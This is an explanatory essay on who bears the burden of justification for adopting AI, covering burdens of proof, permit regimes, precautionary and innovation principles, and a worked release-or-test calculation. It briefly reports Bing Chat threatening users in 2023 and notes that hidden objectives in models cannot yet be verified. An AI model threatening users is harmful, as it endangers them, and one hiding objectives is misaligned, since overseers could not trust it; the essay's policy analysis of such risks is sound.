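# Presumptions for and against AI adoption, and who bears the burden of justification

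## What does it mean to presume for or against the use of AI?

Organisations usually have to decide whether to use artificial intelligence (AI) for a task before anyone knows how well it will perform that task. The rules for these decisions therefore have to settle what happens when evidence is limited or missing. Some rules allow the use until somebody gives a reason to stop it, while others forbid it until somebody shows that it is acceptable. Lawyers and philosophers call this default a presumption.

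The best-known presumption is in criminal law, where a court that cannot tell whether the accused committed the crime must acquit. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit gave the general form in 1983, in a passage that *Legal Argumentation, Constitutional Interpretation and Presumption of Constitutionality* (2006) quotes. Once a certain fact holds, the people bound by the presumption must proceed as if something else were true, until they have sufficient reason to believe that it is not. A judge who acquits need not believe that the accused is innocent, and an official who allows an AI tool under a permissive rule need not believe that the tool works.

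Suppose that a hospital wants to use an AI tool that ranks its emergency patients by how urgently each needs a doctor. The only evidence is one favourable study from another hospital. The study provides some support for using the tool, but the other hospital may have had different patients, better records or more nurses to catch the tool's mistakes. A reasonable person could read the study and remain undecided. Whether the hospital uses the tool then depends on the rule for cases that the evidence doesn't settle.

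### Who must produce evidence, who loses, and how much is enough

Arguments about "the burden of proof" for AI tend to mix up concepts that courts keep separate. *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* (Prakken and Sartor, 2009) distinguishes the burden of production, which is the duty to put forward some evidence, from the burden of persuasion, which determines who loses if the judge or jury is still in doubt at the end. Very little evidence may be enough to meet the burden of production. A separate concept, the standard of proof, sets how sure the judge or jury must be: "more probable than not" in most civil cases and "beyond reasonable doubt" in criminal ones.

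The two burdens can fall on different parties. In a murder trial, a defendant who pleads self-defence must produce some evidence of it. If he does, the prosecution must persuade the court that he did not act in self-defence, and if doubt remains he goes free. A rule for the hospital could work the same way. A nurse who objected to the tool would have to point to some sign of danger. The hospital would then have to show that the danger was not real, and if doubt remained, the nurse's objection would stand.

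In disputes over AI, the term "burden of justification" can cover both burdens. The side that bears it must produce the evidence or reasons needed to overturn the presumption, and risks losing if they fall short.

People also say that the burden "shifts" during an argument. They usually mean what Prakken and Sartor call the tactical burden, which no law assigns. If the hospital submits its study and a critic replies that the other hospital treated hardly any children, the hospital would be wise to answer. If it answers well, the critic would be wise to find another argument. The tactical burden can shift this way any number of times, but the same party still loses in case of doubt.

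The standard of proof can matter as much as the burden. One outside study may be enough for a hospital to show "some evidence of benefit", but even six would probably not prove beyond reasonable doubt that no group of patients will fare worse. Some rules set no standard. *Position* (2026), a paper on what tests of AI behaviour can establish, gives an example from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The Act requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but it sets no threshold for correctness and names no way to check. The paper also argues that governments now demand proof of properties that present methods cannot verify, such as the absence of hidden objectives in a model. If that is right, the presumption will decide many of these cases, because nobody will be able to overturn it.

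Statistical evidence can also contain a presumption that goes unnoticed. The usual test assumes there is no effect unless the data are sufficiently inconsistent with that assumption. Adelman (2004), in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle*, reports the environmentalists' complaint that this treats pollution as harmless until proven otherwise. The same would apply to the hospital's study if it reported "no statistically significant increase in deaths". A small study will often report that even when the tool is dangerous, because it has too few patients to detect the difference. Adelman's remedy is equivalence testing, in which researchers assume a harmful difference of a stated size and the data have to rule it out.

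### False approval and false refusal

Whoever decides about the tool can make two kinds of mistake. A false approval allows something that turns out to do more harm than good, as when the tool ranks stroke patients too low and the staff follow it. A false refusal blocks or delays something that would have done more good than harm, as it would if the tool could have picked out those patients sooner than the nurses do now. Changing the presumption changes which mistake the hospital risks when nobody can tell whether the tool would do more good than harm, but it doesn't improve the tool or the study. Which risk is better to take depends on how likely each mistake is and how bad it would be.

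(Many writers call these type I and type II errors, but they disagree about which is which. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay on the US Food and Drug Administration, uses "type 1" for allowing a harmful drug. Creators' *FDA Policies Kill*, a column about the same agency, uses "type I" for rejecting a good one. Adelman uses it for overregulation, though a label in square brackets inside one of his quotations attaches it to the opposite mistake.)

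The victims of a false refusal are harder to see. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* uses an imaginary child to explain why. If a newly approved drug kills him, reporters interview his parents, and blame falls on the company and the officials who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents and doctors probably never learn that the drug existed. The first mistake brings complaints and lawsuits that tend to correct it, while the second does not. *The Australian experiment*, an article on how Australia decided which surgical and diagnostic procedures to pay for between 1998 and 2004, draws the same contrast.

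Officials who know this have a motive to refuse or to wait. Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered insulin in the early 1980s, recalled that the team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. His supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but would not sign, because of how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong. This is one former official's memory, in an essay written to attack the agency, but the incentive it describes is plausible. The essay also mentions that the FDA did draw some criticism for withholding drugs from AIDS patients, who were unusual in being organised and vocal.

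There is a second reason a false refusal tends to last. Thierer (2022), in *The Proper Governance Default for AI*, argues that people learn what is wrong with a technology mostly by trying it. A hospital that turns the tool away never gets the experience that would show the refusal was a mistake.

False approvals of AI are only sometimes easy to see. California's unemployment agency bought an AI system to detect fraud during the COVID-19 pandemic, and *To AI or Not to AI* (Srinivasan and Laird, 2025) reports that the system led to the invalidation of 1.1 million claims, more than half of them legitimate. Those legitimate claimants knew that their money had not come. But when a hospital's tool ranks a patient too low, she waits an hour longer and perhaps dies of something that kills many people anyway, and her family sees only a crowded waiting room. Someone would have to compare results over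 thousands of patients to find the error. The argument that false approvals correct themselves is fair for a drug with a striking side effect, but it holds for a ranking tool only if somebody keeps the records and looks at them.

### From free use to prohibition

*The Permit Power Revisited* (Biber and Ruhl, 2016) places American regulation on a range from exemption, where nobody needs a permit, to prohibition, where nobody can get one. In between, some activities are "permitted until prohibited" and others "prohibited until permitted". Rules about AI cover the same range, but also include some that involve no outside authority and require only that somebody inside an organisation write down a reason.

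| Rule | Who must act | What silence means | The hospital, with one outside study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | Nobody | Use goes ahead | Uses the tool, and would not have needed the study |
| Notice to an authority | The user notifies; the authority must step in to stop it | Use goes ahead once the user has given notice | Sends the notice and uses the tool |
| Use unless someone records a reason against it | Whoever objects | Use goes ahead | Uses the tool if nobody writes an objection |
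| Use with a recorded reason for it | The user | No use | Must write its case first; the study may or may not be enough |
| Approval that takes effect if the authority stays silent | The user applies; the authority must object in time | Use goes ahead after the deadline | Uses the tool if the deadline passes |
| Approval that needs an express decision | The user applies and persuades; the authority must decide | No use | Waits, and an undecided authority refuses |
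| Prohibition | Lawmakers, who would have to change the rule | No use | Cannot use the tool, whatever the study found |

Free use and notice look almost the same to the hospital, except that under a notice rule the authority knows the tool is there. Biber and Ruhl point out that an agency can demand information about an activity it supervises, or halt it, but cannot bring an exempt activity back under its control. However, the agency normally has to study the whole category of activity before it lets anyone proceed on notice alone.

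Whether a rule requires a recorded reason for using AI or for not using it, its effect depends mostly on the standard that reason must meet. Suppose the hospital needs a reason against the tool, and its head of paediatrics writes, "The study included few children, and a third of our patients are children." That keeps the tool out if any recorded reason will do, but not if the reason has to come with evidence of harm. A hospital that needs a reason in favour might write only, "A study found that it works." Srinivasan and Laird, whose guide is for public agencies in the United States, would not accept that. They want evidence specific to the use in question, including evidence that the AI system beats the alternatives, which for this hospital might be one more nurse at the door. They report that Virginia already requires its agencies to determine that AI is the best of several solutions they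 have considered.

The table orders the rules by how much they restrict the hospital's use of the tool, but this order doesn't show how the rules treat a decision not to use AI. Under free use, the hospital is equally free to do without it. A rule of the third kind can be more demanding than free use if it requires staff who would rather not use AI to explain why, as some "AI-first" policies do.

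Both kinds of approval begin with an application, but they differ in what happens if the authority does not respond. The EU AI Act's *Article 60* gives an example of tacit approval. A company that wants to test a high-risk AI system in real-world conditions must submit a plan to a national authority. If the authority has not answered within 30 days, the plan counts as approved, except in countries whose law does not recognise tacit approval. Under *Article 76*, an authority that objects must give its grounds and explain how the company can challenge them. This approval covers testing but not sale, and a test may last six months, with one extension of six more.

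*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes a strict form of express approval. The US Congress would ban the executive branch from using certain AI systems in areas such as criminal investigation and domestic intelligence, and would have to pass a law to lift the ban for each system. O'Keefe concedes that Congress suffers from gridlock and that his plan could weaken the government's ability to act. An authority that cannot decide, or lacks the staff to read the file, refuses everything by default under an express-approval rule and approves everything by default under tacit approval. Anyone choosing between the two rules should probably first ask how well the authority functions.

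Stricter rules also cost more to satisfy, and Biber and Ruhl note that this cost falls hardest on small applicants because much of it is the same regardless of project size. But the authority learns more about each case and can tailor its conditions accordingly. They conclude that individual review is worth its cost mainly where the possible harms or benefits are large. Prohibition, the strictest option, has some support even among people who want most AI to go ahead. Thierer, for example, holds that innovation should be "innocent until proven guilty" but makes an exception for autonomous weapons.

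### Developing, releasing, buying and relying

"Using AI" involves at least four decisions, made by different people. A company develops a model, then releases it by selling access or letting anyone download it. The hospital buys it, and a nurse relies on its ranking to send one patient in ahead of another. Each decision can have its own presumption.

The law already treats some development and testing differently from deployment. The EU AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, though it does cover tests in real-world conditions. O'Keefe's plan makes a similar distinction. He would bar sensitive government uses by default but approve development and testing for those uses in advance, with a generous budget, because agencies cannot bring Congress a well-specified proposal for a system they have never been allowed to build.

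Deciding to buy an AI model is also separate from deciding to rely on it. In early 2026, the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic fell out over the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's models, and much of the dispute was about the phrase "all lawful use". The Federation of American Scientists' *What exactly does “all lawful use” of AI mean?* (2026) argues that lawfulness is only a minimum requirement and does not settle whether the safeguards for a given use are good enough. A department can have a valid contract for a model without having settled whether an analyst should act on its output.

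A regime can therefore be permissive about one decision and strict about another without being inconsistent. The harm may arise at only one of the stages. A ranking tool on a test server can't hurt anyone until staff act on its rankings. The early stages also produce the evidence that the later ones require. The hospital could buy the tool, run it for three months without showing anyone the rankings, and then compare them with patients' outcomes. This would give the hospital the study of its own that it lacked, which a rule against the purchase would have prevented. Some decisions are also easier to reverse than others. The hospital can switch the tool off, but a company that has let the public download a model cannot recall the copies. If a model could be dangerous as soon as it exists, or as soon as strangers have it, strict rules about decisions like the nurse's would come too late.

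Relying also differs from the other three because it is ongoing. The hospital's patients change and the supplier updates the software, so a tool that deserved approval at first may not deserve it later. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), which compares AI with the certification of aircraft, contends that AI practitioners assume a system in use is valid until something goes wrong. It would put the burden on the organisation using the system to keep showing that the original case for it still holds. Under that rule, the hospital's one study would go out of date, even if it had been enough at first.

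## What do the precautionary principle and its rivals require?

A hospital with one outside study of an AI ranking tool could either adopt or refuse the tool by default, and it needs a reason to prefer one. The best-known reason for refusing is the precautionary principle, often shortened to "better safe than sorry". It grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and writers have since applied it to public health, genetic engineering and AI. Its main rival is the view that a new technology should go ahead unless somebody can show it is dangerous.

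The term "precautionary principle" refers to several different rules, and so do the names of its rivals. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) counts more than twenty definitions of the precautionary principle alone, and some of the most influential don't specify who has to prove what.

### What the texts ask for

The most widely quoted version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, governments may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A government that suspects a pesticide of killing fish therefore can't put off every response until the proof is complete. But the principle doesn't require the government to ban the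 pesticide or the manufacturer to prove anything.

Six years later, a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a stronger version of the principle. The *Wingspread Statement* covers any threat of harm to health or the environment, whether or not the harm would be serious, and drops the condition that measures be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public", but sets no standard of proof. Sunstein (2003) points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that everything depends on what the proponent has to show. Turner and Hartzell (2004) add that the wording leaves open who pays for the precaution and how much would be too much.

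Some versions of the principle do set a standard of proof. Brent Blackwelder, then president of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate committee in 2002 that a risky activity should not proceed until scientific evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Kaivanto observes that this is stricter than "beyond reasonable doubt". No hospital could meet this standard for either a ranking tool or the nurses who currently do the ranking.

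The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) takes a position between the Rio and Wingspread versions of the principle. Under it, precautionary measures must be proportionate to the level of protection the authorities have chosen and consistent with what they have done in similar cases. The authorities must also compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and revise the measure as evidence comes in.

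The Commission's position on the burden of proof depended on whether a product needs approval before sale. If it does, as medicines and pesticides do, the law treats it as dangerous until the company has done the scientific work to show otherwise. For most other products, consumers and the associations that represent them have to demonstrate the danger, according to *The precautionary principle*, an official EUR-Lex summary. Authorities may move the burden to the producer in a particular case, but the Commission declined to make this a general rule.

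Invoking the precautionary principle against an AI tool does not by itself show that its developer must prove it safe. The European Parliament's research service reports that most experts think the principle does not call for specific measures such as bans or a reversed burden of proof (EPRS 2015). Anyone who wants to reverse the burden needs to argue for a stronger version of the principle.

### Four versions, sorted by strength

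In 2002, the legal scholar Richard Stewart distinguished four versions of the precautionary principle, in a list that Sunstein reproduces. All four apply to activities that might cause substantial harm.

| Stewart's version | What it requires | Does the proponent bear the burden? | The hospital's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Uncertainty about the harm does not rule out regulation | No | A regulator may restrict the tool before anyone has proved it dangerous |
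| Margin of safety | The activity stays below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | No | Staff use the tool only for kinds of patient that it is very unlikely to misjudge |
| Best available technology | The proponent adopts the best available safeguards, unless it shows that there is no appreciable risk | Yes | A nurse checks every ranking, unless the hospital can show that checks are unnecessary |
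| Prohibitory | The activity stops, unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | Yes | The hospital leaves the tool off until it can show this |

Rio belongs in the first row. Wingspread shifts the burden of proof but names no particular measure, so it fits either of the last two rows. Sunstein notes that versions of the principle differ in how much evidence triggers a response and in what the response is, and that anyone could add more versions. One might require only that people who create a risk disclose what they know about it. Much of the recent argument about AI concerns rules of roughly that kind.

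Stewart did not endorse the bottom half of his list. In *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* (2002), he holds that regulators should allow for the public's aversion to large harms and for the value of learning more before a risky activity begins, but that uncertainty alone does not justify precaution.

### Does a strong version forbid every option?

Sunstein accepts the weak versions. He calls them a truism, but a useful one, because some people demand certainty before they will accept any cost. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans wanted no costly action on global warming "until we are sure" that it was a problem. Sunstein objects to a rule that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. To be fair to the rule's supporters, he assumes that the risk must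 have some minimal scientific plausibility.

He objects that such a rule forbids everything, including doing nothing. The hospital's tool might rank a stroke patient too low, so the rule forbids the tool. But without the tool, an overworked nurse might miss the same patient, so the rule forbids going without it too. Waiting six months for a better study also risks giving patients the worse method in the meantime.

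The problem also arises in real cases. Kaivanto describes how governments phased out chlorofluorocarbons, the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. Some substitutes proved toxic in animal tests, and some cost many times more, which slowed the spread of refrigeration and its health benefits in poorer countries. The phase-out may still have been right, but it could not have been justified by a rule against creating risks.

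Sunstein argues that many people still find the principle helpful because they apply it to some risks and overlook the rest. People mind losses more than they miss gains of the same size, and new risks alarm them more than familiar ones. The risks they focus on also vary from place to place. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States has been stricter about mad cow disease in beef and donated blood, so it is hard to say which is more precautionary overall.

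Sunstein's complaint that the precautionary principle is paralysing seems right about a rule that forbids any option that might cause harm. It is weaker against a rule that only assigns the burden of proof. Sachs defends the strong principle on this ground in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, arguing that it requires firms to research the dangers of their products before anyone is hurt, but not to eliminate all risk. A law that makes a developer test its tool is not paralysing, since it gives one party a definite task. A milder form of Sunstein's complaint still applies, because patients may suffer while the tool is being tested, and a burden of proof does not by itself make anyone take that suffering into account.

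#### Gardiner's conditions

Other defenders accept that the principle needs limits. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed confining it to cases that suit maximin, the decision rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is far too cautious as a general rule, because it would require people to give up a large and nearly certain gain to avoid a slightly worse result that will almost never happen.

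The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sets out Gardiner's four conditions for using it:

- Nobody can estimate the probabilities of the outcomes with any confidence.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that are unacceptable.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

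The hospital's tool fails the first two conditions, because staff can measure how often it is wrong and they care a great deal about treating patients sooner. A model that might help start a pandemic fits better, but even there the second condition is doubtful if the same model might also help find new medicines. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, which mentions AI as a possible application, warns that ruling out the worst case may also rule out a "miracle" or create new risks.

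Caution may also mean something other than maximin. The encyclopedia reports an example from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about the cause. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary because the lake will recover anyway, or might fail. It would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. We can count the death of the lake as a loss of 12 and the harm to animals as a loss of 5.

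The worst outcome is a loss of 17 with the iron and 12 without it, so maximin favours leaving the lake alone. A second rule, minimax regret, is based on how much worse each choice could turn out than the alternative would have. That difference is at most 5 with the iron and 7 without it, so this rule favours adding the iron. Hansson thinks maximin is the precautionary rule, while other writers prefer minimax regret. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule could capture the idea.

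Martin Peterson raised a more technical objection in 2006, arguing that the principle is incoherent. Some defenders replied that his results do not apply when probabilities are unknown. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends his results to those cases, which include the ones Gardiner cares about.

#### Steel's tests, and Sunstein's own version

The philosopher Daniel Steel responds to Sunstein's objection more directly. He requires precautions to be proportional. This includes consistency, meaning that a version of the principle may not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Among the precautions that pass, he prefers those that cost less.

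Suppose the hospital starts with "avoid anything that could conceivably kill a patient". That rules out both using the tool and going without it, so the rule fails the test. The hospital has to require more evidence before the rule applies, perhaps by changing it to "avoid anything that credible studies link to avoidable deaths". If such studies exist for the tool but not for the nurses, the rule now calls for precaution against the tool. The least burdensome precaution might be to run the tool for three months without showing anyone its rankings.

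This answers the charge of paralysis. But it leaves much to the discretion of whoever sets the trigger, and if credible studies link both methods to avoidable deaths, the hospital faces the same paralysis again.

Sunstein later accepted a narrow precautionary principle. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he defended special precautions against catastrophe when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, as long as regulators also consider the precautions' costs and the dangers those precautions create. He has also argued for paying something extra to avoid irreversible harm, because doing so keeps options open.

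By this point the two sides are not very far apart. Hopster, who defends a version of the principle for climate decisions, observes that everyone working on it seems to agree that a threat must be a realistic possibility for the principle to apply. But one of the main disputes about AI is whether the worst threats are realistic.

### The case for letting technology go ahead

Adam Thierer calls the rival view permissionless innovation. Under a 2016 definition that Kaivanto quotes, experiments with new technologies should generally be "permitted by default" unless there is a "compelling case" that an invention will bring serious harm, and people can deal with problems later. Critics therefore bear the burden of proof, and the standard is fairly high.

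Thierer's main argument, that people learn what is wrong with a technology by trying it, also underlies the proactionary principle. The philosopher Max More proposed it in the 2000s as a direct replacement for precaution. He would put the burden on whoever wants to restrict a technology, and have them count the opportunities lost to the restriction. More contends that precaution would have blocked most past scientific discoveries, because research has to begin before all the information is in. That would be a serious objection to Blackwelder's version, which demands proof that no damage will occur, but it has little force against Rio, which does not require anyone to stop.

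The second argument concerns lost benefits. In a 2019 report that Kaivanto discusses, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, urge policymakers not to let "speculative concerns" hold back the "concrete benefits" of AI. They have a point about systems that already work, but the benefits of a new system, such as the hospital's tool, are often as speculative as the harms.

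The third argument is that precaution protects whoever is already in the market. Established products escape the test that new ones must pass, and as Biber and Ruhl noted of permits, the cost falls hardest on small applicants. Sunstein gives the example of European farmers who appeal to precaution to keep out American competitors, who use more genetically modified crops. The European Commission evidently shared this worry, because one stated aim of its communication was to prevent the principle from becoming "a disguised form of protectionism".

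But established companies also use the rival view. Since 2013, a group of industrial companies called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum has promoted an "innovation principle", under which the EU should ensure that any proposed rule's effect on innovation is "fully assessed and addressed". Kaivanto reports that some critics see this as an attempt by lobbyists to neutralise the precautionary principle.

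The wording allows two readings. Few people would object if officials only had to assess a regulation's effect on innovation, since that adds one more item to the drawbacks they weigh. But if they had to "address" the effect by preventing every loss of innovation, hardly any regulation could pass. The European Commission's position is closer to the first reading, and it describes the principle as a tool for designing laws that favour innovation. Kaivanto finds no agreed definition, even within EU law.

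### Harms that nobody can undo

People can learn from a mistake only if they survive it and can still change course. Applegate, in *The Taming of the Precautionary Principle*, sees precaution as resting on the judgment that, without some advance review, new technologies will cause severe and irreversible harms that could have been avoided. Asbestos is the standard example. By the time researchers had established its link to lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

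A good record may not help much either. The space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites those successes as one reason engineers neglected warnings about the tenth.

Supporters of permissionless innovation can reply that their rule already makes an exception for serious harm. They can add that refusing a technology can also cause irreversible harm, as when a patient dies waiting for a better tool.

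Neither reply seems sufficient for the worst cases. The exception applies only once somebody has made a compelling case, which is hardest for a harm that has never happened. Deaths from a false refusal are just as permanent, but the authority can still reverse its decision the next year. After a large enough catastrophe, or once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, it may be unable to correct its mistake.

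However, this argument applies to far fewer cases than its supporters sometimes suggest. Most uses of AI resemble the hospital's tool, which staff can switch off. For those, a limited trial offers much of the learning Thierer wants while containing the damage.

### Can a regulator follow both principles?

Kaivanto argues that it can, as long as both principles are in their weak forms. He borrows a method called signal detection theory, which determines how strong a piece of evidence must be before somebody should act on it. The regulator can make a false refusal or a false approval. Each has an extra cost, compared with making the right decision in the same circumstances. These costs and the prior probabilities give a ratio:

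R = (probability of harmless × extra cost of a false refusal) ÷ (probability of harmful × extra cost of a false approval)

To minimize expected loss, the regulator should block the technology if the evidence is more than R times as likely to come from a harmful technology as from a harmless one.

Suppose, for example, that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the hospital's tool does more harm than good, and that a false approval would be 30 times as bad as a false refusal. R is then 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 30), or 0.3, and the hospital should refuse the tool unless the evidence favours "harmless" by more than about three to one. If a false approval would be only 3 times as bad, R is 3, and the hospital should use the tool unless the evidence favours "harmful" by more than three to one.

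One small study from elsewhere may be too weak to favour either conclusion by that much. If so, the hospital should refuse in the first case and go ahead in the second, whatever the study found. Kaivanto identifies the first result with the weak precautionary principle and the second with the weak innovation principle. Between these cases, new evidence could change the decision, and he recommends waiting and monitoring. The two principles don't contradict each other, because they apply at opposite ends of the same calculation.

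The model also helps to explain why people disagree sharply. Someone who does not trust the research at all decides by R alone, blocking the tool if R is below 1 and allowing it if R is above 1. A small difference in values can then produce opposite policies. With a 1 in 10 chance of harm, a person who thinks a false approval is 8 times as bad as a false refusal would allow the tool, while a person who thinks it is 10 times as bad would forbid it. Better evidence that they both trusted would bring them closer together.

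Kaivanto uses the same reasoning to defend regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tests a product on a small scale under a regulator's supervision. The small scale limits the harm from a false approval, which makes it reasonable to keep testing rather than ban the product at once. The EU AI Act requires member states to set up such sandboxes. But Kaivanto thinks they are ill-suited to foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. These models have so many possible uses and misuses that nobody can credibly identify the harms.

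The argument leaves most of what people fight about unresolved. Kaivanto argues that strong forms of either principle rest on values that people refuse to trade against anything else. That amounts to assigning an infinite loss to one of the mistakes, so no evidence could change the decision. He shows that the strong forms conflict with each other and with standard decision theory, but this does not persuade someone who thinks no benefit could justify a risk of human extinction. He also concedes that opposing groups will contest the losses and probabilities in the weak version.

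The weak forms, as Kaivanto defines them, also don't assign the burden of proof, which makes them much easier to reconcile. A rule can put the burden on the developer without treating any harm as infinitely bad. European law does this for medicines, as the Commission's communication explains, and lawmakers might do it for AI because developers have the best access to the data. Kaivanto's argument gives no reason to adopt or reject such a rule.

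### Should regulators have to prove harm before they act on AI?

Recent writing on AI has applied precaution mainly to catastrophes. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, and points out that the precautionary principle has spread from the environment to public health and to potentially dangerous technologies generally. O'Keefe's 2026 plan for sensitive government uses resembles Stewart's prohibitory version of the principle, except that the ban ends when Congress lifts it rather than when a scientific test is met.

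Many people in politics and research want regulators to bear the burden of justification. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the risks of large AI models, objecting that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that governments should not change existing rules until they understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computing. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took a more moderate line in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), arguing that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only if the risks they address meet "a high evidentiary standard".

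There is a reasonable case against basing AI laws on estimates of catastrophic risk. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no past data to calibrate such estimates for advanced AI. A government that acts on them may target the wrong danger and then be slow to repeal its law.

Casper and colleagues reply that the available evidence is biased, and that a high standard of evidence would keep it that way. Companies hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users, and the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers even advise companies not to write about dangers in documents that a court might later see. Regulators may never be able to act if they need evidence before they can require disclosure but can't get that evidence without disclosure.

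The paper also compares calls for more evidence on AI with the campaigns that delayed rules on tobacco and fossil fuels. It reports that five of the Bommasani article's 17 authors had industry affiliations that the article did not disclose. Readers should know about those affiliations, but they don't show that the article is wrong. The point about missing information is stronger, and it would hold even if no one involved had a stake in the outcome.

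Casper and colleagues base their proposed remedy on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, and process rules, which limit how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, for example, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules now, since these produce the missing evidence. This is close to the disclosure version of the precautionary principle that Sunstein imagined in 2003. He also suggested matching the response to the evidence, with research first, then disclosure, and controls only when the evidence is stronger.

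They list 15 such measures, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protections. By their count, the EU had nine fully in place in February 2025, while the United States and the United Kingdom each had one, a government AI institute.

Critics may object that paperwork is also a burden and could lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues respond that large developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that if the reports do lead to stricter laws, it will be because people found the evidence persuasive. Both responses are fair, but Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the cost of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", because they compare it with a list of possible disasters rather than measuring it.

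The two camps are closer on disclosure than the titles of their papers suggest. The Bommasani article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. In a successor article published in *Science* in 2025, Bommasani and 19 co-authors ask for policy that speeds up the production of evidence as well as following it.

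Neither side has settled what to do about harm that might occur before the evidence is available. Process rules alone would let a developer release a model while its assessors were still undecided, as long as the developer had registered the model, paid for an independent assessment and published every required report.

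## When is it better to wait for proof of safety?

If assessors haven't yet decided whether a model is safe, its developer can release it, wait for them to finish, or abandon it. Releasing it may hurt people, waiting withholds whatever good it would have done in the meantime, and abandoning it loses all the good it would have done. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, provides a way to compare the three options using five numbers: the chance that the model is dangerous, how much harm it would then do, how much good it would do if safe, how much would be lost by a delay, and how accurate the available test is. People seldom know these numbers precisely, but an example shows which of them matter most.

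### Release, test or refuse

Suppose that a new AI tool would bring a benefit of 100 if it is safe and do harm of H if it is unsafe, and that there is a 10% chance that it is unsafe. Releasing it now gives a 90% chance of gaining 100 and a 10% chance of losing H, so on average it is worth:

0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × H = 90 − 0.1H

The alternative is a test that takes a year. The delay uses up 10 of the benefit, so a safe tool that passes brings only 90. The test catches 80% of unsafe tools and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 such tools, 900 would be safe, and 810 of those would pass. Of the 100 unsafe ones, 20 would slip through. If the developer releases only what passes, testing first is worth:

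0.81 × 90 − 0.02 × H = 72.9 − 0.02H

Refusing the tool outright is worth nothing, good or bad.

| Harm if unsafe (H) | Release now | Test first | Refuse | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 70.9 | 0 | Release now |
| 500 | 40 | 62.9 | 0 | Test first |
| 2,000 | −110 | 32.9 | 0 | Test first |
| 5,000 | −410 | −27.1 | 0 | Refuse |

Testing becomes better than immediate release once H exceeds about 214, where the harm the test prevents (0.08H) equals the 17.1 of benefit it gives up. Of that loss, 8.1 comes from the year's delay and 9 comes from safe tools that fail the test and never reach anyone. In this example, at least, someone who dislikes slow approval should worry as much about false alarms as about the waiting time.

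The rule should therefore let the tool go ahead without a test when the figure is below 214. Testing would prevent some harm, but its drawbacks would outweigh that benefit. Anyone who wants to stop the tool should have to show that it is more dangerous than these figures suggest.

When H is between 214 and about 3,645, there should be a presumption against release, which the developer can rebut by passing the test. A rule must also cover cases where the test never takes place, perhaps because the authority has no staff to run it. The choice is then between releasing the tool untested and refusing it, which are equally good when H is 900. If the authority never responds, a tool with an H of 500 should therefore eventually be approved, as under tacit approval, but one with an H of 2,000 should be refused, even though both are worth testing.

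If H is above 3,645, even a pass does not justify release. A pass lowers the chance that the tool is unsafe from 10% to about 2.4% (20 of the 830 tools that pass), which is still too high for harm on this scale. To meet the standard of proof when H is 10,000, the developer would have to bring that chance below about 0.9%, which this test can't do.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let p be the chance that the tool is unsafe, B the benefit, c the cost of delay, s the share of unsafe tools that the test catches, and f the share of safe tools that it wrongly fails. Testing beats immediate release when:

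H > (1 − p) × [fB + (1 − f)c] ÷ (p × s)

A more accurate test helps most with the worst harms. If the test caught 95% of unsafe tools instead of 80%, the level of harm at which testing becomes worthwhile would fall only from 214 to 180, but the level above which a pass is not enough to justify release would rise from 3,645 to 14,580. If it caught only 20%, testing would be the best choice only for harms between about 855 and 911. A duty to test would then be almost useless, and regulators might as well choose directly between release and refusal. Tests for properties such as the absence of hidden objectives could realistically be this weak.

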